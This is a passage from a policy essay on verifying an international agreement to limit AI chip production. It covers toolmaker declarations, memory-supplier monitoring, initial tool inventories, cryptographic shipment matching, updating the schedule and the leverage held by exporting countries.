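The schedule's most serious weakness is the last row of the table, because Chinese firms already make some of their own etching tools. Governments could require declarations of domestic production, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Toolmakers would then report every machine they build, and inspectors could compare that output with the tools in registered fabs. Baker mentions video surveillance and perimeter monitoring for especially concentrated suppliers. MIRI cites a precedent from the 1987 missile treaty, which for thirteen years let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving certain plants if they were large enough to carry a banned missile. Similar checks at a toolmaker's factory gates would suit lithography machines, which are hard to move discreetly, but spare parts are small enough to leave in a car.

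None of this would find a secret toolmaker. But a country with one would still need high-bandwidth memory to finish its AI processors. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron produce it. Monitoring those three companies would force the country to divert memory or build a second secret factory. This check will weaken if other companies learn to make the memory, or if useful AI chips can do without it.

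A government could also buy tools before the agreement took effect. A list that recorded only new sales would leave out existing stockpiles, such as those of CXMT and YMTC. MIRI's draft gives states 120 days to register their AI chip clusters, and a chip agreement could require a similar opening inventory of tools. Sellers' delivery records would help to check it. ASML must know where it delivered its EUV tools, but makers may have lost track of older etching tools that passed through second-hand dealers. The first inventory would probably have gaps, as UNSCOM's did in Iraq.

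Stockpiled materials are a smaller problem. Photoresists usually deteriorate within about a year in storage, so a hidden fab could not run for long on a single large purchase, though wafers and many spare parts last much longer. For old machines, the agreement could copy MIRI's rule that a broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction. Otherwise an owner could report a tool as scrap and send it to a hidden fab.

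### What a fab would have to reveal

Reports under this schedule would contain information that chipmakers protect. A rival could learn from tier one reports which company was expanding, and the quantities in tier two could hint at how a chipmaker runs its process. Companies would reasonably ask that reports go only to the international body and not to its member governments. The body would then be an attractive target for spies, so it should collect as little as it can.

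Harack and colleagues describe cryptographic commitments, which prove that certain data exist without revealing them. A variation could be used to match shipments. Seller and buyer would each run the shipment's details and a shared secret number through the same one-way calculation and send the body only the resulting code. If the codes matched, the body would know that both had recorded the same shipment, but not what it contained. The companies would disclose the record only if a code had no match.

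This would protect honest trade in tier two materials, but it would not be enough for tools, because the body must know a tool's address to compare it with the register. It also would not help if the seller and buyer agreed on a false story. Inspectors could not judge whether a fab was buying too much photoresist without seeing quantities, so a chipmaker would have to give at least a range for its yearly consumption, and a wide range would leave room for diversion.

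Visits could reveal less than companies fear. Harack and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors have worked with shrouded objects and with outside measurements alone. An inspector looking for 42 missing etching tools needs to count machines and read serial plates, so the owner could cover the control screens. The layout of the machines might still be sensitive.

### Keeping the list current

A list that changed as slowly as the Schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention would fall behind chipmaking. MIRI's draft has a faster procedure for some rules. The head of its technical body could immediately change the limits on AI training, the size of chip clusters that states must declare and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes would expire after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved them. The faster procedure does not cover definitions for chip production, so changes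 to those would go through the ordinary one, in which any Council member can veto a change.

Extending the fast procedure to chip inputs would be sensible, although thirty days is short when fabs order tools many months ahead. Alternatively, sellers could report each year who had bought a product, and the technical body could move it into tier one when leading-edge fabs accounted for at least 95% of sales, and out when their share fell below that. New products have no sales record, so the list would also need broad entries for families of tools, as the Schedules have for families of chemicals.

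Automatic updating has a flaw that matters more for AI than for ordinary export control. If dangerous systems come to need less computing power, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect, older fabs could become dangerous while the criterion still singled out the newest ones. EUV tools might also drop out of tier one as makers of ordinary chips adopted them. Negotiators could avoid this by tying the tiers to the weakest chip that the agreement limits. Immersion tools might then need the strictest reporting even though they have many other buyers, which would make the schedule more expensive for everyone.

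### The sellers' advantage

A schedule built around scarce inputs gives influence to the countries that make them, such as the Netherlands and Japan. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could each veto the sale of a lithography tool to a fab in the other country, even one with a clean record.

*The Closing Window* treats this concentration as an advantage. It argues that governments should preserve it and let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to comply with a future verification regime, so that fewer facilities would need monitoring. Scher and Thiergart similarly value centralised AI computing because it reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. Both arguments are sound from an inspector's point of view. But the sellers would decide which buyers are likely to comply, and the buyers' fabs would depend on the sellers' goodwill indefinitely.

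One answer is to require reports but let nobody block a sale to a registered fab in good standing, as in the schedule above. If the agreement also included licensing, it could let a sale go ahead after a deadline unless the Council voted against it, as Iran's procurement channel did. Sellers would have to register their own fabs on the same terms. Taiwan would need a special arrangement because few governments recognise it as a state. MIRI points out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

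These rules would make the exporters' power less arbitrary, but exporters could still stop deliveries when relations worsened, whatever they had promised. A buyer that expected this would keep developing its own tools, as South Korea did with hydrogen fluoride.
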